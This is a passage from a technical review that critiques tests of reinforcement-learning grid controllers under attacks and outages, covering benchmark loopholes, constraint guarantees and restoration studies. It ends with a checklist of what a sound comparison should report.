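In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) removed one to five lines from a 14-bus grid with 25% more load than usual. A simulated opponent then kept disconnecting lines. The agent's average survival score was between 95 and 99 in every test. Without an agent, the score fell from 70 with one line removed to 1 with five removed.

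The only baseline was a grid with no agent, so a simple rule might have done as well as the agent. The agent scored lowest after a single lost line, which should be the easiest case. The grid has 20 lines, so the single-line test covers only 20 starting outages. The opponent could only disconnect lines, which leaves out generator failures and false measurements.

A benchmark's rules can also make a controller look more resistant to attack than it is. In the AI4RealNet challenge, the simulated attacker does not attack a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service. The controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore deliberately disconnects one such line in each region. This cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed scenarios from 679 to 706. The team points out that the drop in attacks reflects lower exposure, not a better ability to withstand them.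 An attacker free to choose another line could exploit the weakened network.

The study's baselines are more informative about the two families of constraints. A published optimiser used alone completed 70 of the 764 scenarios, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing, mainly because it requested changes in output that the generators could not deliver. But removing the same optimiser from the full controller, which simulates each proposal first, cut completions from 706 to 631. Learned components added no detectable benefit in the versions tested. On the final test, the controller completed 91% of scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%. It made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds. The line-flow benchmarks lacked a baseline of this kind, which a learned policy should have to beat.

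*Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to control batteries after an attacker reduces the output of several generators. An optimiser selected the most harmful attack for each grid state. The policy stayed within all limits in 500 test scenarios, and its cost differed from the optimum by an average of 5.2% on a 30-bus grid and 2.0% on a 57-bus grid.

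The constraint is soft once the policy is in use, although the paper calls this guaranteed constraint satisfaction. Training starts with a projection but phases it out, and the final network acts without a check. With no violations in 500 test scenarios, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The paper elsewhere reports 5,000 test scenarios, which would lower this bound to 0.06%.

The test also favoured the defender. Every generator the attacker could target had a battery at the same bus, and each battery started with enough energy for at least 11 hours at full power. In the paper's voltage example, the attack lowered the voltage at the worst of the three buses shown to 0.97 p.u., still within the 5% band. The test did not include attacks on the batteries, the lines or the controller's measurements.

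Testing threats one at a time can underestimate their combined effect. *GRID-MRI* (2026) simulated coordinated attacks on a 39-bus grid. The grid stayed stable under each attack alone but collapsed when the attacks were combined, with losses 3.7 and 4.1 times the sum of the separate effects.

### Tests of load restoration

After a blackout, a controller must decide which customers to reconnect and how to use limited local generation. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin, 2026) compared a learned controller with predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a plan using the latest forecasts. The tests covered six hours after an outage on a 13-bus network.

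| Controller | Average outage | Load restored |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with fast adaptation to new outages | 135 min | 96% |
| Predictive control | 185 min | 82% |
| MAML, an earlier adaptive method | 204 min | 44% |
| Learned, starting from a previous policy | 230 min | 68% |

These are averages over 15 scenarios. The ranking of the two weakest controllers depends on the metric, since MAML restored less load than the other but had a shorter average outage. The percentage restored doesn't show whether customers lost power again. In one example, predictive control reconnected many customers early but had to disconnect some of them later when wind output fell.

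The comparison depends heavily on forecast quality. In a separate test with perfect forecasts, predictive control scored 19.98 and the best version of a simpler learned controller scored 18.95. With forecast errors of 25%, predictive control fell to 12.86, while the learned controller scored 16.70. Forecast errors may not explain the whole gap, because the learned controller trained in a full power-flow simulator while predictive control used a linear model.

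The test provides little evidence about voltage safety. It enforced voltage limits only through a penalty in the objective, and the results include voltage curves but no violation rates. Projection layers tested on other feeders constrain voltages directly, within the accuracy of their models, although ul Abdeen and colleagues state that reinforcement learning can't. Demand and network layout also stayed fixed, and the simulation left out the fast changes that follow each reconnection.

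*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Frequency and Voltage-Constrained Networked Microgrid Restoration* (Selim, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers the start-up itself. On a 123-bus network, voltage built up in 0.01 seconds on average, and the controller stayed within a 5% budget for uneven power sharing between inverters. The average doesn't show how long the slowest start took, and meeting the sharing budget doesn't establish that every voltage stayed within its limits.

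Restoration studies also tend to assume that the controller's computers and communication links still work. The review *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026) finds this assumption in work on restoration, network switching and dispatch. A storm or attack that causes an outage may also interrupt the data the controller needs.

### What a sound comparison must report

A comparison of soft and optimisation-based constraints should give both the same sensors, delays and errors in the line data. It should also report:

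- violations of each limit separately, with the share of steps, the worst excess, the longest unbroken violation and the share of episodes affected;
- whether each violation already existed when the controller acted or followed from its action;
- the trained policy with and without its correction, and the same correction applied to a policy that does nothing;
- how often and how far the correction changed an action, and how often it needed slack or found no permitted action;
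- the penalty weights and safety margins that the researchers tried, with similar tuning effort for both families;
- baselines that involve no learning, including a simple rule and an optimiser whose proposals a simulator checks;
- operating cost, switching, curtailment and unserved demand, together with the slowest decision time;
- which disturbances the test included, how many actually occurred, how deep the loss was and how long it lasted;
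- the number of independent episodes and of training runs, including failed runs, with paired differences and an upper bound wherever the observed rate is zero.
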